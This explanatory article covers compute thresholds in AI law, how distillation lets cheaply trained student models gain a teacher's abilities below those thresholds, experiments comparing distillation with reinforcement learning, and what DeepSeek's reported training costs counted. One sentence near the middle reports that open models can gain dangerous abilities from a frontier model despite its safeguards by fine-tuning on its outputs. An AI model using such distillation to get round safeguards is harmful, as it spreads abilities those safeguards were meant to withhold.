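# Distillation, Disputed Training Costs and Compute Thresholds in AI Regulation

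## How compute thresholds work and why distillation troubles them

A compute threshold is the amount of computation used to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model above which a law places extra duties on the model's developer. Lawmakers turned to such thresholds because a developer can work out how much computation the training will take before there is a model to test. The European Union, California and New York have compute thresholds, and the United States federal government had them until 2025.

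Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, usually stronger model, the teacher. The student can gain abilities that took an enormous amount of computation to produce, while its own training takes far less. A law that counts only the student's training may miss a capable model whose teacher had already exceeded the threshold. Researchers and regulators disagree about how far this undermines the thresholds, partly because they disagree about which operations to count.

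### Counting operations

Training a model means using vast amounts of simple arithmetic to adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Each step, such as a multiplication or an addition, is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and training compute is the total number of these operations. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, warn against confusing that total with a chip's speed, which is measured in FLOP per second. A law review article, *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, likens compute to the distance a car has travelled. An Nvidia A100 chip can perform at most 312 trillion operations per second, so running at that rate for a week would take about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP.

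For language models a short formula gives a good estimate:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is training compute, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training text. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) explain the factor of six in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research service. Passing one token forward through the model takes about two operations per parameter, and working backward to find how each parameter should change takes about four more. Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only part of the network, so for them P covers only the active parameters.

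Training a small model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens of text takes 6 × 10^9 × 2 × 10^10, or 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP. One A100 at full speed would need about four and a half days, and in practice longer, since real training runs reach only 20% to 60% of a chip's peak. The formula is also fairly accurate at large scale. For Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, it gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and a detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25.

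Training compute matters to regulators because it helps predict how well a model will perform. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, falls smoothly as parameters, data and compute grow. The relationships follow power laws, and some hold across more than seven orders of magnitude. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the exponents as about 0.076 for parameters and 0.095 for data, so ten times the parameters cuts the loss by roughly 16% and ten times the data by roughly 20%, provided nothing else holds the model back. Scaling up therefore lowers loss predictably, but each further reduction requires a much larger and more expensive training run.

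But compute alone does not determine how well a model performs. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Rae, Vinyals, Sifre and colleagues (2022) trained a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and four times the data. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tests. Loss also does not directly measure the abilities that worry legislators. Early versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, could barely do arithmetic, and the skill then appeared rather suddenly at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, according to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*.

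### The thresholds in law

| Rule | Line, in FLOP | What crossing it triggers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, through Commission guidelines | 10^23 | A sign that the model is "general-purpose", whose provider owes documentation, transparency and a copyright policy | Duties apply since 2 August 2025; the guidelines themselves do not bind |
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | 10^25 | A presumption of "systemic risk": the provider must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce risks, report serious incidents and secure the model | In force; duties apply since 2 August 2025 |
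| California, SB 53 | 10^26 | Published safety information and incident reports, with further duties for developers with large revenues | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 | Safety and incident-reporting duties close to California's | Signed December 2025; takes effect January 2027 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | Reports to the government on training plans, security and safety tests | Revoked January 2025 |
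| US AI Diffusion Framework | 10^26 | A licence to export the parameters of closed models | Government announced its withdrawal in May 2025 |

A model above the EU's higher threshold is presumed to pose systemic risk, though its provider can try to rebut that presumption with evidence. The Commission can also place a model below the threshold in the systemic-risk category on other grounds. The tenfold gap between the EU and American state thresholds reflects different aims. When Heim and Koessler wrote in mid-2024, a handful of existing models had probably passed 10^25, and no developer had officially reported one above 10^26.

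### A first filter and its critics

Heim and Koessler defend thresholds as an initial filter. Companies plan large training runs carefully because they are expensive, so they know roughly how many operations a run will use before it starts. A duty to notify the government or guard the model against theft can apply from that point. Outsiders can also check the figure, since a cloud company can see how many chips a customer used and for how long without looking at the customer's data or model design. The duties also fall on companies that can afford them, since by Heim and Koessler's estimate the computing time for 10^25 operations cost about $7 million, and for 10^26 about $70 million.

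On this account, a model that crosses the threshold gets closer scrutiny through capability tests and risk assessments, and the results determine which safeguards it needs. One precedent is the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires risk assessments for very large online platforms, defined as those with at least 45 million monthly users. Heim and Koessler call compute "a very crude proxy" for risk, because compute correlates imperfectly with loss, as does loss with capability and capability with risk.

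Distillation also challenges Heim and Koessler's claim that developers cannot easily dodge the count. For a given architecture and training algorithm, a company that uses less compute gets a weaker model. They grant that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability, but expect this to happen gradually. They also thought it unlikely that improvements made after pre-training, the main run over a huge body of text, would let a model overtake rivals trained with orders of magnitude more compute. That is partly why they would count only pre-training. Later fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total, and re-measuring every fine-tuned version would be very burdensome and bring little benefit.

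The 1% figure is out of date. Erben, Heim and colleagues cite an estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from January 2025, used about 20% of its compute after pre-training, and they admit that they would not have foreseen this a year earlier. The AI Act's definition of training compute is broader than Heim and Koessler advised, and explicitly includes the compute used to generate synthetic data (training data produced by an AI model).

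Sara Hooker, then head of the research lab Cohere For AI, doubts that compute thresholds select the right models. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, collected cases of small models beating much larger ones. For example, Llama-3 with 8 billion parameters easily outperformed Falcon with 180 billion. On one public leaderboard, the best daily scores of models with at most 13 billion parameters rose from an average of 38.59% to 77.15% in about two years. These comparisons are weak evidence against the thresholds because they concern model size, while the laws count compute. By the 6 × P × D formula, an 8-billion-parameter model uses as much compute as a 180-billion-parameter one if it trains on about 22 times as many tokens. But Hooker is right more broadly that better data and methods keep raising the performance achievable with a given amount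 of compute, which a fixed threshold does not account for.

Hooker also objects that no government has explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26, and that the rules are vague about how to count compute. One of Hooker's examples is distillation. Small models are often trained on synthetic data from a much stronger teacher model, and the resulting gain in performance barely shows up in the student's own compute count. Hooker would replace the fixed threshold with one that adjusts to each year's models, and would combine compute with other measures in a risk index.

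In *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, a 2024 essay for the newsletter Hyperdimensional, the policy writer Dean Ball compared compute thresholds with American banking law, which treats banks differently according to their capital. Banks generally want to grow, but compute is a cost that developers would want to cut even without regulation, and a threshold gives them one more reason to do so. Ball saw two poor options for regulators. If they keep raising the threshold, it covers only the richest firms, while smaller ones soon reach the same abilities with less compute. If they leave it alone, it gradually covers much of the industry. Ball would still keep a reporting requirement at the frontier, and in a later Hyperdimensional essay he called the 2023 executive order's threshold "a plausible first draft", good enough for getting four large companies to talk to the government.

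So the camps disagree less than the titles suggest, and the defenders argue mostly from cost. Transformer's late-2024 article *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* points out that without some cheap filter, a regulator would have to demand dangerous-capability tests of every new model, which would crush startups and waste effort on thousands of harmless systems. User numbers, the obvious substitute, become known only after release. Erben and colleagues, replying directly to Hooker, would use the threshold to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models and leave a small but dangerous model to the Commission, which can designate it on other grounds.

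This is a good answer if the aim is to catch a dangerous ability the first time it appears, since the first model to have it will probably be one of the largest. It does little to address later models with the same ability. Transformer leaves open, in a footnote, whether thresholds should fall as dangerous abilities spread to smaller systems. Distillation is one way to spread them quickly.

A related objection concerns compute used after training. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) describes how a model below the threshold might match one above it if its operator uses more compute on each answer, though the gains from many of these techniques plateau. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) notes that neither the EU threshold nor the revoked federal one attaches any duty to this compute, and concludes that thresholds are still useful for pre-screening but not sufficient on their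 own. Distillation differs in that the missing compute was used in training, but of a different model.

### How distillation works

Distillation began as a way to make models cheaper to run. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) started from the observation that a trained classifier assigns a probability to every possible answer, and that even the small probabilities carry information. A classifier shown a picture of a BMW will give "garbage truck" a tiny probability, but a far higher one than it gives "carrot". A student model trained on these probabilities can learn something about what cars resemble, which it could not learn from the label "BMW" alone.

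The procedure runs as follows. The developer trains the teacher, then feeds it a set of examples and records its probabilities for each. Because a confident teacher puts nearly everything on one answer, the developer softens the probabilities with a setting called temperature, T:

q_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the teacher's raw score for answer i and q_i is the resulting probability. Suppose the raw scores are 9 for BMW, 3 for garbage truck and 0 for carrot. At the normal setting, T = 1, the probabilities are 99.7%, 0.25% and 0.01%, so the last two would have little effect on the student's training. At T = 5 they become 68%, 21% and 11%. The developer trains the student to reproduce these softened probabilities at the same temperature, often mixing in the correct labels, and then sets the temperature back to 1.

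Hinton and colleagues tried this on images of handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test set, and a smaller one trained in the ordinary way made 146. When the smaller network also learned from the large one's softened probabilities, it made 74. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of distillation, because the ordinary small network had none of the usual protections against overfitting. A second test provides stronger evidence. The researchers removed every 3 from the smaller network's training data, so it could learn about 3s only from the large network's probabilities for images of other digits. After they corrected a single setting that made it answer "3" too rarely, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set.

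In a language model, the possible answers are all the tokens that might come next, so the same method needs the teacher's probabilities at every step. A developer can get these from its own models and from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. A company that sells access to a closed model can withhold the probabilities.

A student can instead learn from the teacher's written answers. The developer sends the teacher a large number of prompts, discards the bad answers and trains the student on the rest as ordinary text. Each token carries less information this way, because the student gets only the word the teacher produced and not the probabilities of the alternatives. But the method works with any model that will answer questions, including a competitor's. It can also take very little compute. Erben and colleagues report one case in which a model with 1.3 billion parameters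 went from 45% to 68% on a test of school mathematics after training on synthetic data, which added about 2% to the compute used in its original training. They also say that such small models seem to lack the flexible reasoning of larger ones outside the subject of that extra training.

Most distillation probably takes place within one company, which trains a very large model and uses it to teach smaller ones that cost less to run and answer faster. Hinton and colleagues had this use in mind. If the large model is over a threshold, its developer already has a regulator's attention, and the smaller models raise few new questions. Distillation is more awkward for regulators when the teacher and student models belong to different companies, perhaps in different countries.

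### What belongs in the count, and in the price

Whether a distilled model crosses a threshold can depend on which compute is counted, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a teacher with 500 billion active parameters is trained on 40 trillion tokens of text. Its training takes 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, above every threshold in the table. The teacher then generates 1 trillion tokens to train a student with 10 billion parameters. Training the student takes 6 × 10^22 FLOP, below every threshold in the table. Generating the tokens takes about 10^24 FLOP, at two operations per parameter per token, or roughly 17 times as much compute as training the student. If the developer keeps only one answer in ten, the teacher must generate ten times as many tokens, which takes 10^25 FLOP. Counting both that and the student's training puts the total just above the EU's threshold for systemic risk. If the teacher's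 own training also counts, the total exceeds 10^26 FLOP.

The student's abilities came from the teacher, which is a strong reason to count the teacher's compute toward the student's total. But a teacher may have hundreds of students, some of them tiny, and adding the teacher's full training compute to each student's total would put small developers over thresholds that are meant to spare them. Some developers couldn't calculate this total anyway. Erben and colleagues mention UltraFeedback, a public dataset that includes text from 17 models, many of them closed models whose training compute isn't public. They also observe that when developers train on human-written text, nobody counts the effort that went into writing it.

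Reported training costs raise a similar difficulty. Companies do not always disclose their training compute, or even track it exactly, as *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) notes, so a reported cost often serves as public evidence of how much a model took to build. Heim and Koessler's figure of $7 million for 10^25 operations covers only the computing time for one final run, at an optimistic rental price. It excludes staff, experiments and failed attempts, and the figure for a distilled model may also exclude the cost of its teacher. A low figure might therefore mean that capable models have become cheap enough to fall below the thresholds, or only that it omits most of the cost.

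## Experiments comparing distilled models with models trained directly

To measure what distillation adds, researchers can train one copy of a pretrained model on a teacher's outputs and another copy without a teacher, then compare their scores. DeepSeek, the Chinese company that developed R1, did this in its paper on the model, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It used Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model with about 32 billion parameters from Alibaba, another Chinese company.

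### Distillation against reinforcement learning

DeepSeek trained the copy without a teacher by reinforcement learning (RL). The model attempted maths, coding and science problems, automatic checks marked its answers, and training made successful kinds of attempt more likely. The training ran for more than 10,000 steps, with 512 attempts in each.

The distilled model was trained on about 800,000 examples of text, without any RL. About 600,000 of these were solutions to reasoning problems. To produce them, DeepSeek had an intermediate version of R1 attempt each problem several times and kept only the correct solutions. The other 200,000 covered tasks such as writing and translation, and came largely from the training data and outputs of an older model, DeepSeek-V3.

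| Test (score in %) | RL copy | Distilled copy | R1 itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 47.0 | 72.6 | 79.8 |
| MATH-500 (easier competition maths) | 91.6 | 94.3 | 97.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science) | 55.0 | 62.1 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2 | 57.2 | 65.9 |

The distilled copy probably also used less compute. It trained on 4.3 billion tokens of examples two or three times, which takes about 2 × 10^21 FLOP by the 6 × P × D formula. DeepSeek does not report the average length of the RL copy's attempts. If they averaged about 5,400 tokens, as the distillation examples did, generating and training on them took about 7 × 10^21 FLOP.

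The gap may be wider for smaller models. DeepSeek's early RL runs on a 7-billion-parameter model and a 16-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model did not meaningfully improve their AIME scores. A maths-specialised 7-billion-parameter model did better, reaching 22.3% after RL, but a distilled model of the same size, built on a newer base model, scored 55.5%.

These experiments test distillation against only one company's RL method, and a better method might have narrowed the gap. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar comparison at Alibaba that measured compute directly. Both methods started from an 8-billion-parameter model that had already learned from a teacher's written answers and scored 55.0% on AIME 2024. RL raised the score to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU-hours. On-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own answers and learns from the teacher's probabilities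 for each token, reached 74.4% in 1,800 GPU-hours.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes the saving to how much information the model gets from each attempt. An RL attempt may run to thousands of tokens but receives a single score, while a teacher gives feedback on every token. Alibaba also measured the share of problems the student solved at least once in 64 tries. This share stayed at 90.0% after RL and rose to 93.3% after distillation, which would fit the idea that RL mainly makes a model more reliable at what it can already do. But the exam had only 30 problems, so the difference amounts to one problem.

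### A thousand examples

DeepSeek's student trained on 800,000 examples. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, got much of the same improvement from 1,000. They collected 59,029 questions, mostly in maths, and had a Google model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, write out its reasoning and answer for each. They then removed badly formatted examples and most questions that either of two Qwen models could already answer. They chose 1,000 of the remaining examples across about 50 subjects, favouring those with long reasoning.

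Training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on these examples took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct is a version of the base model DeepSeek used, with extra training in following instructions. Its score rose from 26.7% to 50.0% on AIME 2024 and from 49.0% to 56.6% on GPQA Diamond. The AIME score rose further, to 56.7%, when software made the model reason for longer when answering questions by adding the word "Wait" each time it was about to stop. The model scored higher than OpenAI's o1-preview on AIME (44.6%) but far lower on GPQA Diamond (73.3%).

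The 1,000 examples contain 4.7 million tokens. Training made five passes over them and used about 4.6 × 10^18 FLOP. According to the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), Alibaba pretrained the Qwen2.5 models on 18 trillion tokens. Pretraining the 32-billion-parameter model therefore took about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, about 760,000 times as much.

| Training added to Qwen2.5-32B | Estimated FLOP | Share of the base's pretraining | AIME 2024 |
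|---|---|---|---|
| s1, 1,000 examples | 4.6 × 10^18 | 0.0001% | 50.0% |
| Distillation from R1, 800,000 examples | 2 × 10^21 | 0.06% | 72.6% |
| RL without a teacher | 7 × 10^21, if attempts averaged 5,400 tokens | 0.2% | 47.0% |

Including the base model's training, every model in this table took 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, about a third of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The student that solves seven in ten AIME problems took practically the same amount of compute as the model that solves one in four.

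Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that the base model could already reason, because its 18 trillion training tokens included a great deal of reasoning, and that their training merely activated this ability. By their own grading, only 53.6% of the 1,000 examples reach the right answer, which supports their view because the student can hardly have been learning correct solutions. If they are right, s1 is less of a problem for compute thresholds than its tiny training run suggests, because most of the compute behind the ability was used to train the base model, and a count that includes the base model covers it.

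The base can only be part of the explanation, though. A week after releasing s1, the same researchers retrained the model on the same 1,000 questions, with R1's reasoning in place of Gemini's. Its score on AIME 2025, an exam that came out after s1, rose from 26.7% to 50.0%. The base and the questions were the same, and the training was still tiny compared with the base's, so most of the difference presumably came from the teacher. Single AIME scores call for some caution, because the tables in *s1* give DeepSeek's distilled 32-billion-parameter model 72.6% on AIME 2024 in one place and 58.3% in another, but a rise from 8 problems to 15 out of 30 is still large.

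The student's count also leaves out the work of making the data. Gemini's reasoning averaged about 3,600 tokens per question, or some 210 million tokens for the full set. Google does not publish the model's size, so outsiders cannot calculate the compute, but even a teacher with 30 billion active parameters would have used about 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP, nearly three times as much as the student's training. The selection of examples also mattered, as training on a random 1,000 gave only 36.7% on AIME 2024. Training on all 59,000 did about as well as training on the chosen 1,000 but took 394 GPU-hours instead of 7.

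### Who pays for the teacher

None of these figures includes the teacher's training. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, a study from Apple, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) worked out when distillation still saves compute if the teacher's training is counted. They trained students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens, and fitted a formula that predicts the student's loss. Their students learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token throughout pretraining, whereas DeepSeek's were already pretrained and learned from written answers. The teacher's size and training data affected the student's loss only through their effect on the teacher's loss.

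In simplified form, the total compute is:

C ≈ 6 × N_S × D_S + 2 × N_T × D_S + 6 × N_T × D_T

N_S and N_T are the numbers of parameters in the student and the teacher, and D_S and D_T are the numbers of tokens each trains on. The terms cover training the student, running the teacher to produce probabilities for the student, and training the teacher. Busbridge and colleagues include or omit each of the teacher's two terms depending on the situation. For example, a company that already runs the teacher as a product may leave out the term for the teacher's training.

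Training a student with 3 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens takes 5.4 × 10^21 FLOP. If its teacher has 10 billion parameters and trained on 1 trillion tokens, adding the compute used to calculate the teacher's probabilities brings the total to 1.1 × 10^22, and adding the teacher's training brings it to 7.1 × 10^22. Dividing the teacher's training compute equally among ten such students brings the total for each to 1.7 × 10^22. The highest count is 13 times the lowest, although the student and its loss are the same in every case.

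When the teacher requires no extra compute, distillation beats direct training up to a certain amount of compute, which is larger for larger students. Beyond that amount, direct training catches up, because a model trained directly on enough text can learn all that its size allows, while a distilled model is usually also limited by its teacher. When all the compute used to train the teacher is counted toward a single student, direct training is always better. Busbridge and colleagues remark that they should have expected this, since otherwise training a second model first would be better than spending the same compute on the model one wants. Distillation can be better again if the teacher has many students or other uses.

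The advantage of distillation therefore depends partly on how the teacher's compute is counted. A developer with access to a teacher does save, because the money spent on the teacher cannot be recovered. But for a regulator who uses compute to estimate capability, dividing the teacher's compute among more students is a problem, because it lowers the figure for each student without making the student any less capable.

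Apple's result may not carry over to reasoning models. Busbridge and colleagues measured loss on English web text, which is plentiful, so direct training was always an option. Long, correct solutions to hard problems are scarce, and DeepSeek got them by training a much larger model with RL. A developer who wants a small reasoning model may do better by training a large teacher first, even for one student. No experiment described here tests this, because neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba counted the teacher's training as part of the student's.

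Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the compute behind AI models, applied the same breakdown to regulation in an essay written with contributors to a Google DeepMind policy newsletter. It finds that current policies typically count only the student's training run. Its example is DistilBERT, an early distilled language model that kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the teacher's training compute.

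Some rules leave out other compute too. Epoch AI estimates that generating synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 took about a quarter as much compute as pretraining the model. The AI Act would count the compute used to generate that data, but the revoked US executive order did not. Epoch AI knows of no rule that counts the compute used to train reward models, which score a model's answers during RL.

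Counting all compute would not fully fix the measure, because some operations add far more ability than others. Epoch AI gives the example of OpenAI's o1, which it believes was built on GPT-4o with less than 10% extra compute. On GPQA Diamond, o1 scored 77% and GPT-4o scored 48%, though part of the gain came from longer reasoning when answering. Like Heim and Koessler, Epoch AI would still keep compute as a first filter.

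### What students fail to learn

Early attempts to distil commercial chatbots were much less successful than DeepSeek's. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, trained open models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on conversations with ChatGPT. Human raters rated about 70% of the best student's answers as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of factual knowledge, coding and general problem-solving, the students did no better than before this training, and sometimes worse. The students had learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style, but their answers often contained errors that raters without special knowledge missed.

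Two other findings from the same study help explain why later students did better. The researchers trained one model only on ChatGPT's answers to questions about facts from Wikipedia. With about 6,000 generated examples, it improved greatly on that kind of question and came close to ChatGPT. They also found that starting from a larger base model helped far more than adding conversations. DeepSeek's distillation had both advantages, since maths and code made up three quarters of its examples and its base model was larger than any in the 2023 study. DeepSeek also checked the solutions, which nobody had done for the ChatGPT conversations. The tests in its comparison cover maths, science and code, so they do not show whether the student gained as much in other areas.

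A weak base model still limits how much distillation helps with hard problems. *The Distillation Game* (2026) reports training Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model, on reasoning from commercial models by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the distilled models scored between 52% and 55%, against 3% for a model trained only on questions and final answers. On the harder MATH test, they scored between 12% and 16%, against 11% for the model trained without the reasoning.

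Using a better teacher does not always help, either. Busbridge and colleagues found that as the teacher improves, the student eventually stops benefiting and then gets worse, an effect called the capacity gap. They attribute it to the difference in how well the two models can learn, which depends only partly on their size. The effect does not always appear in practice. In *ActionOPD* (2026), which trained models with 4 and 8 billion parameters to carry out tasks as agents, the stronger of two teachers produced the better student at both sizes. All the students also improved on tests outside their training, by 3.3 to 6.9 percentage points on average.

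Agent tasks, which take many steps and use tools, are a harder case for distillation than exam questions because one bad step can spoil those after it. Distillation can still work here with little data. In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026), a model with 9 billion parameters was trained on 2,322 records of a stronger model using websites. It beat GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on WebArena, a test of such tasks, and also improved on kinds of site it had not seen in training. Both of the models it beat date from 2024, so the result does not show that a small model can match the current frontier.

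However, copying successful runs may not teach a student to recover from dead ends. *Progress-Aware Distillation for Mitigating Stagnation in Small Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a student with 1.7 billion parameters that learned web research from GPT-4.1. Where the teacher made steady progress, the student got stuck and repeated nearly identical searches. One likely reason is that its training data contained only runs that reached the right answer, which include few such recoveries.

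On-policy distillation should help with this, since the student gets feedback on its own attempts, but it seems to need a teacher with knowledge the student lacks. *Agentic-OPD* (2026) tested a variant in which the teacher is the student with access to extra information. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* reports that this variant matched RL on reasoning problems with a fiftieth of the compute or less. On search tasks, three models trained this way ended within one point of their starting scores, well below RL. Using earlier versions of the model as teachers worked better and improved on RL alone in all five areas tested.

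Distillation can also pass on dangerous abilities. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) reports that open models can gain some of them from a frontier model despite its safeguards.

Some recent distillation methods do not train the student. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (2026) defines distillation broadly enough to include lasting changes to any part of an agent, not just the model's parameters. *D-Skill* (2026), for instance, compares how a teacher and a student handle the same tasks and turns the differences into a "skill", a readable guide that the student uses from then on. One teacher-student pair is GPT-5.6 Terra and the cheaper GPT-5.6 Luna. The student's parameters do not change, so its training compute does not increase.

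## What DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure counted

DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 and R1, the reasoning model it built on V3, on 20 January 2025. Headlines put the training cost at about $6 million. Nvidia's share price fell about 17%, and some observers accused DeepSeek of misreporting its costs. The figure is probably accurate, but it covers only the last part of the work.

### From GPU-hours to dollars

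The figure comes from a table in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. It added up the hours the chips ran and multiplied the total by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour.

| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
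| Training to handle longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

DeepSeek did not pay this sum to anyone. The company mostly runs its own data centres, according to *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. The $2 hourly rate is low but not absurd. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives H100 rental prices of $2.49 to $2.69 an hour in April 2026, and at those prices V3's GPU hours would have cost between $6.9 million and $7.5 million.

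The costs left out of the figure matter much more than the price. DeepSeek wrote that the figure covers only V3's official training and excludes "the costs associated with prior research and ablation experiments". An ablation experiment trains a model with and without some feature to see whether the feature helps. The report includes results for eight such models, used to test two features of V3's design. Four had 2.4 billion active parameters and trained on 1.33 trillion tokens each, and four had 20.9 billion and trained on 540 or 578 billion tokens. By the 6 × P × D formula, the eight took about 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP, or 11% of V3's own pre-training. At V3's cost per operation, that is about $600,000 to test two ideas that worked, and the cost of testing the ideas that failed is unknown.

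### R1's additional $294,000

In September 2025, *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper. It included DeepSeek's first estimate of R1's training cost, which was not in the January version, as CTV News reported in *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*.

The expanded version of *DeepSeek-R1* explains the calculation. DeepSeek used 512 H800 chips for about 198 hours to train R1-Zero, a preliminary model that learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone. It then used them for about 80 hours to train R1 itself. Creating training data took another 5,000 GPU-hours. The total is about 147,000 GPU-hours, or $294,000 at $2 an hour. DeepSeek separately mentions earlier experiments with a smaller model on older A100 chips.

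R1's training started from V3-Base, the pretrained version of V3, so the $294,000 is on top of V3's cost, as Scientific American pointed out in *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. Together they come to about $5.9 million. CTV News reported the $294,000 alongside a 2023 remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that "foundational model training" had cost much more than $100 million. The two figures are not comparable because R1's figure leaves out that stage.

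The disclosed figure was lower than outsiders had expected. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* estimated that the same stage cost about $1 million. The estimate assumed that each training step used 1,024 questions with 64 answers each, which the essay named as its largest source of uncertainty. Patel and colleagues suspected that DeepSeek had kept quiet about R1's compute because the number would reveal more chips than its public story suggested. But DeepSeek eventually reported using a quarter as many chips for R1 as for V3.

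If the disclosure is right, the RL and related training took about 5% of the GPU time behind R1, well below the estimate of 20% of compute that Erben and colleagues cited. R1 is therefore weaker evidence than it seemed in early 2025 that post-training takes a growing share of compute, though later models may be stronger evidence. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* puts the growth of compute for reasoning training at about tenfold every three to five months.

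### Checking V3's compute

V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. The usual formula gives:

C ≈ 6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

This is a third of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and a thirtieth of the American 10^26.

*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by DeepSeek's engineers, puts the training work at about 250 billion operations per token. The formula gives a slightly lower figure, 222 billion, because it ignores the operations a model uses to relate each token to earlier ones. At 250 billion per token, pre-training took 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP.

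The reported GPU-hours are consistent with this. The engineers measured the cluster's speed at 273 billion tokens a day, so 14.8 trillion tokens would take 54 days. Running 2,048 chips for that long takes about 2.67 million GPU-hours, almost exactly the number in the cost table. Each chip performed about 385 trillion operations per second, or 39% of its peak speed for 16-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI calculated a utilisation of 23% for the same run, mainly because it used the chip's higher peak speed for 8-bit arithmetic, which DeepSeek used for much of the training. Both percentages are normal for a large training run. Epoch AI found it more puzzling that the run had cost so much, and explained that mixture-of-experts models are hard to train efficiently because the chips must constantly exchange data. It found no evidence that DeepSeek had understated its costs.

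These checks rely on DeepSeek's own measurements, but evidence from other sources supports the same conclusion. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used general scaling formulas to predict that training a model like V3 would take 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP and about 2.5 million GPU-hours. V3's figures also look ordinary beside those of other developers. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, lists about 1.4 million GPU-hours for Olmo 3.1, a 32-billion-parameter model trained on 6.1 trillion tokens, and about 6 million for Apertus-70B, trained on about 15 trillion. By the 6 × P × D formula, Olmo's developers got about 0.9 × 10^18 operations out of each GPU-hour, Apertus's about 1.05 × 10^18 and DeepSeek about 1.2 × 10^18. All three used chips of the same generation, and faster 8-bit arithmetic could easily account for DeepSeek's higher figure.

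Dario Amodei, the chief executive of DeepSeek's American competitor Anthropic, accepted the $6 million at face value. But he noted in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that outsiders can verify the size of an open-weight model but not how many tokens it trained on. To reach 10^25 FLOP, V3 would have needed about 45 trillion tokens, three times the reported number. DeepSeek would then also have had to understate its GPU-hours or overstate its chips' efficiency.

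So V3 almost certainly falls below the EU threshold if only its own training counts. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took about twelve times as much compute, is well above it. In DeepSeek's tests, V3-Base beat the base version of Llama 3.1 405B on most benchmarks, including MATH (61.6% against 49.0%) and the programming test HumanEval (65.2% against 54.9%). DeepSeek ran both models itself, and an independent tester might have found a smaller gap, but Llama probably wouldn't have done well enough to justify twelve times the compute. Epoch AI notes that Llama 3 70B performs much worse than V3 despite taking about twice the compute, and attributes V3's advantage to better algorithms and perhaps better data. Deliberate distillation from R1 cannot explain V3-Base's results, because DeepSeek added R1's answers only in post-training.

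### What the rival figures measure

Patel and colleagues call the $6 million headline figure wrong. They estimate that DeepSeek's servers cost about $1.6 billion to buy and another $944 million to operate. They believe the company had access to around 50,000 chips from Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H800. DeepSeek shares these chips with High-Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund that founded it, and the two companies use them for trading, research and answering users' questions as well as for training.

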